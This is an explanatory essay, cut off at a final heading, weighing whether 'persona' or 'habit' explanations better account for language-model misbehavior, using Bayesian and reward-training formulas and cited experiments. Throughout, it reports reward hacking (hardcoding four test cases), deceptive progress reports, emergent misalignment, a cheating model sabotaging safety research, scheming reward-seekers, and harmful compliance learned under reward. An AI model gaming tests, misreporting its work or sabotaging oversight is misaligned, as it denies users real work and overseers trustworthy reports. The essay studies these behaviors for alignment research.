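# Whether the persona and habit explanations of language-model misbehavior can be told apart by experiment

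## What are the character and habit explanations of misbehavior?

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes cheat on tasks or deceive the people they work for. Researchers explain this in two main ways. The character explanation is that training brought out a personality the model had already learned to portray from human writing. The habit explanation is that training rewarded certain acts in certain situations, and the model came to repeat them there. Which explanation developers accept affects how they try to fix the misbehavior and how far they should expect it to spread, though it isn't obvious that the two explanations disagree.

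Suppose a programmer gives a coding model a function that should count the working days between two dates, and asks it to make four failing tests pass. A real solution would handle weekends, public holidays and leap years. Instead, the model writes code that returns the expected number when the input is one of the four pairs of dates in the test file. All four tests pass, but the function works no better than before for any other pair of dates. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward by satisfying the check without doing the intended task.

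According to the character explanation, the network was trained on text by and about programmers, including some who rig a test to finish work sooner. At some point in training, the assistant that the network portrays became more like those programmers. The cheating comes from a trait, and a person with that trait would probably also exaggerate in a progress report.

According to the habit explanation, the model was rewarded for passing tests, and recognizing the tests was a way to pass them. Its tendency to do so therefore grew in situations similar to those where it had led to reward. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a dishonest character, and the same model might be scrupulous when preparing a tax return.

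### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network to predict how a very large body of text continues, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The resulting base model continues documents of any kind. In post-training, they train the base model to answer reliably as a helpful assistant. Both stages shape the model's policy, written π(y | x), which maps any input x to the probabilities of the possible outputs y.

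Post-training methods include supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply an input with a finished response and adjust the network to make that response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own responses, and a reward determines which of them become more probable. For code, developers often use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the finished program passes its tests, not on how it passes them.

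Imagine the network makes eight attempts at the working-days function. Seven are honest, have bugs and fail, for a reward of 0. The eighth recognizes the tests and gets a reward of 1. In a simple version of a common recipe, each attempt moves the network's weights θ in proportion to

(r − r̄) ∇θ log πθ(y | x),

where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average over the group, and the rest is the change in weights that would make this attempt more probable. The average here is 1/8. The cheat therefore gets a push of +7/8, and each honest attempt gets −1/8. Training makes honest work on this problem less likely at the same time as it makes cheating more likely, without anyone having intended either.

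This is the simplest form of the habit explanation. The formula has no term for a character, but it doesn't rule one out, because it adjusts the weights of a network that has already learned a lot about people in pretraining.

### The character explanation, from 2022 to 2026

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a network trained only on text will sometimes form approximate representations of the writers' beliefs and goals, because these help to predict the next word. He illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of propositions, the second believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labels showing who wrote each one.

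The network still learned to infer the type of author. By the fifth token of an article, a simple linear readout of its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, could identify the type with 98% accuracy. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state for articles by the first kind of author, and it produced propositions of that author's kind 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no coherent beliefs about the toy world, but it could act like any one of its authors given the right internal state.

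That intervention is a simple form of what researchers now call steering. Steering means adding or removing a direction, which is a pattern in the activations that goes with some concept, to see whether behavior changes. It tests whether information that can be read out of the network also affects the output. Andreas also describes an example with real text, in which a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favorable, with 92% accuracy. Forcing that neuron to its highest or lowest value controlled the tone of the reviews that the network wrote. Tone is very different from a disposition to cheat, though, and Andreas claimed only that such representations were partial.

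The pseudonymous writer janus gave the idea its best-known form the same year in the essay "Simulators". The essay compares the network to a set of physical laws, and the characters in its text to the things that move under those laws. On this view, a character can have goals while the network has none.

The essay was mostly about base models. Scott Alexander applied the idea to assistants on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post that the RLHF Book, an online text about post-training, dates to January 2023. He reasoned that if developers punish a network for simulating bad characters, it will simulate good ones: "Now it only ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant" (HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless).

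In 2022, hardly any text existed by or about a character like the Assistant. nostalgebraist (2025) argued in *the void* that developers had asked networks to portray a character they had barely described, and that the networks filled in the rest, partly from what people wrote about chatbots. On that account, a willingness to cheat on tests might be a trait the network added where the developers' description left a gap.

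Marks, Lindsey and Olah named this view and stated it more carefully in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), but they did not claim it was original. They define a persona as a character that the network learned to simulate in pretraining. In their account, post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. They treat each training example, an input x and a response y, as evidence about the Assistant's character and ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They use this idea to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, can produce broad misbehavior, including talk of harming humans.

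Some invented numbers show how the inference would run in the working-days case. Say the network starts out treating the Assistant as a careful engineer with probability 95% and as a corner-cutter with probability 5%. The careful engineer would write test-recognizing code one time in a hundred, the corner-cutter four times in ten. After one such example, Bayes' rule gives

P(corner-cutter | cheat) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.68.

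One training step would move a real network much less than that. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence doesn't quite support the literal claim that fine-tuning is an update of probabilities over hypotheses. Still, the arithmetic shows why the character explanation leads people to expect misbehavior to spread. The probability has shifted toward a character who cuts corners, and such a character would also cut corners on tasks other than writing date functions.

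### The habit explanation and the doubters

The habit explanation is more or less the ordinary account of reinforcement learning, in which rewarded acts become more likely, applied to a language model. No comparable series of essays has developed it. Its best precedent is a set of game-playing networks that Marks and colleagues themselves cite. These networks started from random weights, saw no human play, and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning. They had no stock of human characters to draw on, so reward alone can evidently build goal-directed behavior. But a coding model starts from a pretrained network, and the precedent doesn't settle what reward does to such a network.

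Marks and colleagues give three reasons to expect post-training to reuse what a network learned in pretraining. A pretrained network can already model a huge variety of people pursuing goals, most of what developers ask an assistant to do is something a person might plausibly do, and training tends to adapt existing machinery before building more. They concede that reuse may weaken as post-training grows. Post-training grew a lot during 2025, but their intuition, which they don't present as a measurement, is that the persona model predicted behavior about as well afterwards.

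Current models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The forum post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence) suggests that, in its simplest form, such a chain consists of producing an answer, writing "wait", producing a different answer, repeating this a few times and picking the best. The network needs circuits to avoid repetition, to stop the loop eventually and to compare the candidates with the question. None of these has much to do with personas. Reinforcement learning compares many such chains and strengthens whatever contributed to the successful ones, including these circuits.

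Character can still affect which answers the model considers and which one it picks. In the post's example, a robot is going to make coffee and finds a baby between itself and the machine. A robot with a friendly character wouldn't think of kicking the baby aside, or would reject the idea after considering the result. Likewise, in the coding case, a model with a conscientious character might never propose recognizing the tests, or might propose it and then reject it. But when reward depends only on passing the tests, training also favors any change in how the model proposes and picks answers that leads to more passes, and some of those changes may have little to do with the Assistant's character.

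This post calls persona theory an incomplete account of how AI behaves, but it accepts the persona selection model as roughly true for now, so it isn't a defense of the habit explanation. Its main concern is that future reinforcement learning may push models well past any character in their training data.

### Who holds which position

Few people in this debate think that one explanation covers everything. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is and set out a range of possibilities. At one end is the "shoggoth", named after a Lovecraft monster, in which the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end is the "operating system", in which the network has no goals and runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program. Between these is the "router", a fairly simple mechanism that post-training might build for choosing which persona to portray.

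The router is the most interesting of these for the present question because it would let a model behave dishonestly without portraying a dishonest character. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the assistant to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to portray a lying Alice, or it could learn to portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so no persona has lied in the second case, but the user still gets a false impression of what the system knows. The router selects between characters, but the way it switches looks a lot like a learned habit.

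Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI and led early work on emergent misalignment, leans toward the character explanation. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Qureshi (2026), he granted that neural networks can learn very specific, almost memorized behaviors, such as writing insecure code when asked for code and behaving normally otherwise. But he expects something broader. He argued that an assistant who is malicious about Python and decent about everything else would have a very odd personality that pretraining data doesn't contain, so a generally bad character is easier to find.

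According to Qureshi's written summary of the interview, Evans's current guess is that most sophisticated agency in models runs through personas, but that reward hacking may point to some motivation to maximize reward that is not fully integrated into the Assistant. The wording is Qureshi's rather than Evans's, so it is limited evidence of what Evans thinks. If the summary is accurate, a leading proponent of the character explanation thinks it may not fully account for reward hacking, the behavior in the working-days example.

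Much of the striking evidence for the character explanation also comes from supervised fine-tuning, where researchers choose the bad examples and the network imitates them. Code that recognizes tests typically arises under outcome reward, where the network finds the cheat without being shown it. An explanation that works for imitation may not carry over to reward, so it has to be tested there too.

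Evans described a model that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, trained in a realistic setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers then used the model for safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the research. A bad character may well explain the sabotage. But working as a coding tool in a codebase is also quite close to the situations in which cheating had been rewarded, so a defender of the habit explanation could attribute the sabotage to habit.

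The two explanations also suggest different repairs. If cheating changes the Assistant's character, developers might change what the cheat implies about that character, for instance by permitting it in the training instructions (inoculation prompting). If cheating is a habit, they would look for every kind of task where sloppy tests had rewarded it and retrain the model on those tasks. Better tests would help in both cases, so their success wouldn't show which explanation was right.

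The cheat on the working-days function can't decide the matter either, since both explanations account for it. An observation O favors one of them only if

P(O | character) / P(O | habit)

differs from 1, and proponents have to commit to those probabilities before they look at the result. The observation might concern what the model does on tasks where cheating never earned anything, or which activations drive the cheat and whether they existed before post-training. A single model could also cheat from character in some situations and from habit in others, so the test has to apply to particular behaviors as well as to whole models. Which observations, then, should differ if one explanation is true and the other false?

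## How does each side make its explanation measurable?

The character explanation has a version that someone could, in principle, calculate with. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining gives the network a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like (helpful, rude, manipulative and so on). Each post-training example (x, y) then raises the weight of the hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y, and lowers the weight of the others. They state this in words. In symbols it is the same Bayes' rule as in the working-days example, extended to any number of personas and examples:

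p(k | D) ∝ p(k) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, k)

Here k is one possible persona for the Assistant, and p(k) is its weight after pretraining. D is the set of training examples, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ, k) is the probability that persona k would respond to the i-th input with the i-th output. ∏ᵢ multiplies these probabilities over all the examples, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that the weights add up to one.

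Training leaves a distribution rather than a single character, so what the model does with a new input x is a mixture:

π(y | x) = Σₖ p(k | D, x) p(y | x, k)

The weights now depend on x as well as D, because a conversation is also evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues use this to explain jailbreaks in which the prompt contains a long run of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In their explanation, the examples are overwhelming evidence for an Assistant that complies with everything.

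The formula also shows why the wording of a training example should matter. In the invented numbers for the working-days function, one cheat raised the corner-cutter's weight from 5% to 68%. Now suppose the instructions had asked for code that passes the four tests by any means. The careful engineer might then write test-recognizing code 60% of the time instead of 1%, and the corner-cutter 70% instead of 40%. The same code now raises the corner-cutter's weight only to

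(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.06.

This is the reasoning behind inoculation prompting.

### What is k?

To calculate a number from the formula for a real language model, researchers would need a list of personas, their starting weights and their response probabilities, but nobody has these. Marks and colleagues list "What, precisely, is a persona?" as a question for future work, along with which kinds of learning their model rules out.

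Marks and colleagues' treatment of tool use shows why the second question is hard. No persona from pretraining knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so post-training has to teach it. They count this as the network learning a new fact about the Assistant. But if every persona k gives the correct syntax a probability of nearly zero, changing the weights on the existing personas won't produce it. The personas themselves have to change, and the formula doesn't specify how. It also has no term for reward. Under outcome reward, the network generates the outputs it is trained on, and training makes some of them less likely. The claim that "the output is evidence about the Assistant" therefore needs some amendment before it covers the eight attempts at the working-days function.

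The forum post *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* defines a persona as a model's "relatively stable motivational profile across contexts", which includes its drives, its values and their order of priority. This definition almost automatically rules out persona as the explanation for a cheat that appears in only one kind of task. Marks and colleagues explicitly deny that the Assistant has to be one coherent character across contexts, so persona could explain the same cheat on their version. Anyone who tests "the persona explanation" has to choose one of these versions first.

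A persona is also hard to observe. *R²A* (2026), a paper on training models to act according to a persona, treats the persona as a hidden state that can't be read directly from the output, and uses the model's overall course of action as a stand-in. The paper compared 165 persona prompts on the same 672 questions, some calling for the model to intervene and others for it to complete the task as normal. Prompts that made a small model (Qwen3-8B) better at the intervention questions generally made it worse at the normal tasks. The paper's own method scored 75% on the former and 82% on the latter, and no prompt matched both scores. So a list of personas made by writing descriptions and using them as prompts could easily miss the character that training produces, if training produces a character at all.

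### The habit explanation has no such formula

As of October 2026 nobody appears to have published an equally formal statement of the habit explanation for language models, although the literature is large and one could have escaped notice. The nearest candidate is the behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, set out in 2025. It looks at "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside the network chooses its actions, and at which of them training would keep. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, puts this as a maximization. Researchers should look for the pattern c with the highest value of

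P(c influences behavior in deployment | c chooses the actions in training).

Several different patterns score well. One pursues reward itself. Another, a schemer, pursues an unrelated long-term goal and seeks reward so that it survives into deployment. The post also describes "kludges", which pursue a collection of narrower aims that were rewarded in training, such as hardcoding test cases and flattering the user. All three would cheat on the working-days function. They would behave differently later, because a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks probably wouldn't pursue a strategy unlike anything in those tasks.

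A kludge is close to a habit, but it has aims that it pursues for their own sake, whereas the tendency in the habit explanation doesn't need to aim at anything. A more serious mismatch is that the behavioral selection model doesn't specify what a cognitive pattern is made of. A corner-cutting persona is a cognitive pattern too, and training on the four tests would keep it for the same reason it would keep a kludge. Marks and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. Researchers can use the behavioral selection model to work out which behavior training favors, but it does little to settle the dispute about character and habit.

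Psychologists have studied habit for much longer, and they do have formulas. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reviews two of their accounts. The older one equates habit with model-free learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how well each act has paid in each situation and doesn't plan ahead. A simple version is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r − Q(s, a)),

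where Q(s, a) is the estimate for act a in situation s, r is the latest reward and α controls the speed of learning. The newer account ties habit to repetition, so an act gets stronger each time the agent performs it, whether or not it paid:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1 − H(s, a)).

Reinforcement learning on the working-days function resembles the first sense of habit. Supervised fine-tuning on insecure code involves no reward, so it can produce a habit only in something like the second sense. Its results therefore test the reward version of the habit explanation only indirectly.

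Psychology also has a standard experiment called outcome devaluation. As *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes it, an experimenter trains an action that produces an outcome, then makes the outcome worthless. The action stops if it was goal-directed but continues if it was habitual. The paper proposes a version for language-model agents that have learned from the consequences of their actions. For the working-days function, a researcher might tell the trained model that nobody will run the four tests and that a reviewer will try other dates. If the model still special-cases the four pairs of dates, it presumably isn't doing so to pass the tests.

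One problem with this test is that the researcher's message changes the input, so a habit tied to the old situation might lapse just because the situation looks different. The test is also hard to interpret in people. According to the same paper, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy volunteers by training them far beyond what learning required, and failed each time. When people do keep responding after devaluation, the cause may be either a strong link from cue to response or poor knowledge of which response produces which outcome.

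The biggest problem here is that devaluation separates habits from goal-directed actions, but the character explanation leaves open which kind a bad character's actions are. A programmer who rigs tests to get home early would stop once rigging was useless, but one who is just sloppy would carry on.

### Inference and accumulation

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) draws a contrast that is easier to test, though it concerns how misbehavior spreads more than where it comes from. On the *inference* account, bad training data serves as evidence about who produced it, and the model updates its representation of the author it is imitating. Because the model uses that representation on every subject, its behavior changes on every subject. On the *accumulation* account, misbehavior spreads as a by-product of optimization. Training pushes the weights in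 whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also cause misbehavior on unrelated tasks.

Nadaf identifies three points on which the inference and accumulation accounts disagree. If inference is right, the link between bad medical advice and bad behavior elsewhere exists before the bad training begins. Keeping the model's representation of the author out of its activations during training should also stop the spread, whereas accumulated side effects could still spread by another route. The accounts also disagree about what happens when a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects. Inference predicts more broad misbehavior, because an author who gives bad advice on medicine, finance, sports and code is more clearly a bad author than one who is wrong about medicine alone. Accumulation predicts less, because each subject gets a smaller push. Nadaf's experiments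 on one 14-billion-parameter model favored inference on all three points. These effects came on top of a larger drift that appeared under any fine-tuning, even on harmless data.

These definitions are the most precise available, but accumulation isn't quite the habit explanation. A habit should appear only in situations similar to those that rewarded it, whereas accumulation can spread behavior to very different ones without changing the model's character. Both can be part of one view of training, but they make opposite predictions about whether a model that cheats on date functions will also lie about its tax advice.

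### Five criteria

In practice, researchers look for signs that seem to go with character or with habit, rather than calculating p(k | D) or Q(s, a). Five of these signs come up repeatedly.

One measure is origin, meaning whether the thing driving the behavior existed before reinforcement learning. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, to detect emotional content in text. The probes did equally well on base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and the paper presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. That seems too strong. The result shows that the representations existed early, but a habit would use early representations too, since a network can't learn to special-case four dates without some prior representation of dates. Marks and colleagues also warn that current tools may find reused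 representations more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards their own view.

The structure in Nadaf's title existed before the bad fine-tuning, but Nadaf found it in a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training created it.

The next three criteria are breadth across tasks, sensitivity to how training frames the behavior, and mediation by trait representations. Mediation means the behavior depends on an internal pattern for a trait such as dishonesty, so removing the pattern removes the behavior. Unlike a probe alone, steering can test for this.

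Ease of removal is the least developed measure. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment in which researchers train an open-weight model to respect a rule, then train it in a sandbox that pushes it toward violations, and count how many exposures it takes to reverse its disposition. They would also run the two stages in the opposite order and compare supervised learning with reinforcement learning. Nadaf instead measures how strongly one has to steer an edited model before the misbehavior returns. If it returns at the same steering strength as before the edit, the edit only suppressed it.

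| Criterion | If character is right | If habit is right | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | What drives the cheat was in the network before reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning built it | Marks and colleagues; *Whether, Not Which*; Nadaf (before the bad fine-tuning) |
| Breadth across tasks | Related misbehavior appears on tasks that never rewarded it | Cheating fades as tasks become less like the rewarded ones | Marks and colleagues; *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*; *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* |
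| Framing of training | Permission to cheat during training prevents the spread | Permission is one more cue, and the cheat becomes tied to it | Marks and colleagues; Nadaf |
| Mediation by trait representations | Removing the pattern for a trait such as dishonesty stops the cheat | The cheat survives, because something more specific drives it | Marks and colleagues; Nadaf |
| Ease of removal | Retraining on one task reduces cheating on all of them | Each kind of task needs its own retraining | *Alignment by Socialization*; Nadaf |

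Most of the predictions in the habit column follow from the general idea of a rewarded tendency, and no proponent has endorsed them in print. The predictions about removal are the least certain on both sides. A strong character might resist retraining or collapse after a little contrary evidence, depending on the network's confidence in it, which nobody has measured.

### When the criteria disagree

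The criteria don't always give the same answer. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year is 1984, when the first film takes place, it behaves like the evil one. The evil Terminator is obviously a character from pretraining, so the behavior counts as a persona by origin. But it appears only with a particular cue, as a habit would. The persona selection model can accommodate this because the weights p(k | D, x) depend on the input, but then the narrowness of a behavior is no longer evidence against the persona explanation.

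The opposite combination, a broad preference that arose in post-training, also exists. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a dice problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model, continuing the user's text rather than the Assistant's, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it consistently favored its preferred outcome, while its base model typically gave the two about equal probability. The preference affects even another speaker's lines, and this breadth suggests character. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. They also consider the possibility that the network itself acquired the preferences, in which case breadth would be a sign of something other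 than a persona.

Reinforcement learning can also put the criteria in conflict. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, a character based on a written constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and penalized it for complying with plainly worded ones. Without the character training, the rate of harmful answers to math-style requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. With it, the rate reached 60% in the same number of steps and caught up by step 120.

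The breadth and origin of this behavior closely fit the habit explanation, although the penalty for complying with plain requests forced some of the narrowness. Reminding the models of their constitution didn't restore their refusals either. But character training clearly changed how they misbehaved. In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the preceding reasoning argued that the rules didn't apply (for instance, that a shiv was "just a small weapon"), compared with 34% for the model without character training. That looks more like a principled character making excuses than a habit, but the two kinds of model ended up giving harmful answers about equally often.

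In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating in coding environments. The character-trained models learned to cheat on new coding tasks, but they still cheated less than the original model on written tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". The trained character seems to have continued to limit cheating on written tasks but not on coding tasks.

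"Persona" therefore covers several claims that can be true or false separately: that the machinery came from pretraining, that the disposition extends across tasks, that training works by changing the network's estimate of who is speaking, and that a representation of a trait causes the act. "Habit" combines the denials of these claims with a positive claim about reward, which most of the criteria don't test. If each of the five criteria gave a yes or no, there would be 32 possible results, and each explanation in its pure form would predict only one. The results for the Terminator model and the coin flips are already among the other 30.

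## Could character and habit be two descriptions of the same trained policy?

The persona and habit explanations both describe the trained policy π(y | x). We may be able to restate whatever one implies about that policy in the terms of the other. If so, they would be two ways of describing the same facts, and neither would be more correct than the other.

Suppose a model writes the working-days function and then, in the same conversation, a progress report on some other work. The model has had no reward training yet, and the numbers here are new and invented. It portrays a corner-cutter in 2% of conversations and a conscientious engineer in the other 98%. The corner-cutter rigs the tests 50% of the time and writes a deceptive report 40% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 1% for the conscientious engineer.

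About 1.5% of the model's conversations contain rigged tests. Its report is deceptive 27% of the time after rigged tests and 1.4% of the time after honest code, because rigged tests are a strong sign of a corner-cutter. But those three percentages also describe the model's behavior completely, without reference to characters. A second model that rigged tests 1.5% of the time, and deceived at a rate that depended on whether the conversation already contained rigged tests, would produce each possible conversation as often as the first model does.

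This is an instance of a theorem in game theory that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. A player can pick a complete plan at random before the game and stick to it, or can randomize separately at each move. If players remember everything they have seen and done, either method can produce any pattern of outcomes that the other can. A language model meets that condition as long as the whole conversation is in its input. So for any finished model, a description in terms of characters has an exact counterpart in terms of situations and tendencies.

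### Reward training as Bayesian updating

The case for equivalence extends to training as well. Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to the one they started with, π₀. For a given input x, the training then tries to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x, y) is the reward for output y and E is the average over the outputs of the model in training. D_KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same outputs, and it grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. The number β sets the price of moving away. With a large β the model barely changes, and with a small β it will change a lot for a little more reward.

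The policy that maximizes this is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the trained model is the posterior. This appears to help the persona selection model considerably, because its own version of Bayes' rule had no term for reward.

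It is weaker support than it looks. The update in Korbak and colleagues' version is over possible outputs, while the update in the persona selection model is over possible characters, so connecting the two takes a further step.

### Reweighting and reshaping

The derivation that follows comes from neither Korbak and colleagues nor Marks and colleagues, although it only substitutes one formula into another. Suppose the starting model is a mixture of personas k:

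π₀(y | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) p₀(y | x, k)

For each persona, define

Zₖ(x) = Σ_y p₀(y | x, k) exp(r(x, y)/β),

which is high if that persona often earns reward on input x. Putting the mixture into the formula for π* gives another mixture, with new weights

p*(k | x) = p(k | x) Zₖ(x) / Z(x)

and new behavior within each persona

p*(y | x, k) = p₀(y | x, k) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Zₖ(x).

Multiplying these together cancels Zₖ(x) and recovers the original formula, so the split is exact. Training has *reweighted* the personas, favoring those that earn more reward, and *reshaped* each of them to earn more. The persona selection model describes reweighting. Reshaping is closer to the habit explanation, since it makes the rewarded act more likely whichever persona is speaking.

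Suppose that, for both types of engineer, honest attempts at the function all fail, cheating earns a reward of 1, and β is about 0.22. Training then multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(1/β), which is about 100.

| | Corner-cutters | Conscientious types | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 2% | 98% | |
| Share after training | 41% | 59% | |
| Cheating before | 50% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
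| Cheating after | 99% | 33% | 60% |
| Deception elsewhere before | 40% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Deception elsewhere after, if the new shares carry over | 40% | 1% | 17% |
| Deception elsewhere after, if they don't | 40% | 1% | 1.8% |

Cheating rises from 1.5% to 60%. Changing only the shares would raise it to 21%, and changing only the behavior would raise it to 35%.

The character and habit explanations differ in the last two rows. The formula for π* covers one input at a time and has no term linking the working-days function to a progress report. If the network keeps a single estimate of who the Assistant is and uses it everywhere, the corner-cutter's share of 41% applies to progress reports too, and deception there rises about ninefold. If the network has learned that the Assistant is a corner-cutter only when the input contains four failing tests, deception elsewhere does not change. A defender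 of the habit explanation would predict the second result and could reasonably call the change in shares a habit too.

(The table assumes that reshaping stays on the coding task. A conscientious type who has learned to rig tests a third of the time might also become less careful about reports, which would raise the last two figures.)

### One policy, many mixtures

On the coding task itself, the only observation is that cheating rose from 1.5% to 60%. This can't settle how much of the change was reweighting, because the answer depends on how one divides up the starting model, which has no built-in division.

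At one extreme, we can treat the whole of π₀ as a single persona. There is then nothing to reweight, so all of the change is reshaping. At the other extreme, we can define a separate "persona" for every possible output, each of which always produces that output. These personas can't be reshaped, so all of the change is selection. Both descriptions give exactly the same π*. The mathematics allows the second description, although no one would call something that always produces the same output a character.

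The theoretical paper *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a model's output distribution as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, with the weight of the ill-behaved component determining how aligned the model is. It also notes that any division of a distribution into two parts leaves one part at least as well behaved as the whole and the other at least as badly behaved. This is because the behavior of the whole is a weighted average of the behavior of its parts. Being able to write a model as part good character and part bad is therefore no evidence that it contains either.

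Even a sensible-looking division into types can mislead. Suppose the 2% who often rig tests write deceptive reports 1.8% of the time, the same as everyone else. Cheating is still 1.5% before training and 60% after, and deception before training is still 1.8%. But deception now stays at 1.8% after training, even if the new shares carry over everywhere, because rigging tests is not a sign of a deceptive character in this case.

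Researchers could tell these two starting models apart before any reward training by having each model do both tasks in the same conversation and checking whether deceptive reports are more common after rigged tests. The rate of deceptive reports after rigged tests is 27% in the original example and 1.8% in the revised one. A proponent of the character explanation therefore doesn't have to choose the personas after seeing the result of training. The correlations in the starting model limit which personas the proponent can choose, and they imply a prediction about how far the effects of training will spread.

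### Where the accounts can still differ

All of this concerns the optimum, and real training usually stops before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses Korbak and colleagues' result and says that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early at a chosen KL distance. Early stopping also keeps the model close to π₀, but the paper describes its formal convergence to Bayesian inference as doubtful and results about the limit as only suggestive of what happens in practice. Korbak and colleagues also note that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain why reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in one set of experiments.

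These gaps weaken the claim that reward training *is* Bayesian updating. They don't help much in separating character from habit on the training task, because a policy that falls short of the optimum can also be described in more than one way. The two accounts can still differ on what the model does with inputs that training didn't cover, what internal computation produces the behavior, and how the model responds to more training.

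Further training could have different effects depending on whether the shares apply everywhere or only to coding. Suppose developers take the model that cheats 60% of the time and train it on honest progress reports. A corner-cutter writes an honest report 60% of the time and a conscientious type 99% of the time, so each report is evidence for the conscientious type. If the shares apply everywhere and the network updates like an ideal Bayesian, seven reports bring the corner-cutter's share from 41% back to about 2%. Deception returns to 1.8%, but cheating on the function falls only to 35%, because the conscientious type still cheats a third of the time there. If the shares apply only to coding, cheating stays at 60%.

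Real networks need more than seven examples, but perhaps not many more. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning an emergently misaligned model on a few hundred benign samples restored its alignment. We would expect such a quick recovery if the bad training had mainly changed the weights on existing characters. But a shallow habit might disappear as quickly. To tell these apart, researchers would have to choose benign examples very different from the original bad ones, and measure both the original bad act and the broad misbehavior.

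Some evidence also bears on whether training reshapes personas as well as reweighting them. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) distinguish between the Assistant shifting toward a darker character and damage to the network's general ability to portray distinct characters. They fine-tuned models from four families on insecure code, with secure code as a control. They then asked each model to play 100 personas and to rate 30 items from a moral values questionnaire from 0 to 5, ten times per item.

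Because the prompt specifies the persona, this roughly measures p(y | x, k), the probability of answer y to item x, with the persona k held fixed. That distribution changed a lot. GPT-4o chose the extreme ratings, 0 or 5, for 19% of answers before fine-tuning on insecure code and 73% after. Answers from the same persona to the same item also became less consistent, and Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% across the four families.

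Training on secure code, the control, also raised GPT-4o's extreme ratings to 48% and lowered average consistency by 60%, so much of the damage seems to come from this kind of fine-tuning in general. But the extra damage from insecure code appeared in all four families, and GPT-4o still answered every item correctly on a simple lookup task with the same response format. In Qwen3-235B, one of the models, Costa and Vicente also found that the activations for 1,000 persona prompts varied along fewer effective dimensions after training on insecure code.

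This result counts against the strictest version of the character explanation, in which training changes only how much weight each character gets and not the characters themselves. It doesn't favor the habit explanation either, since a tendency tied to coding tasks shouldn't change how a role-played character rates moral statements. A defender of pure reweighting could still argue that a prompt asking for a retired teacher fits many possible retired teachers, and that training shifted the weights among them.

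### Does a character need a matching part?

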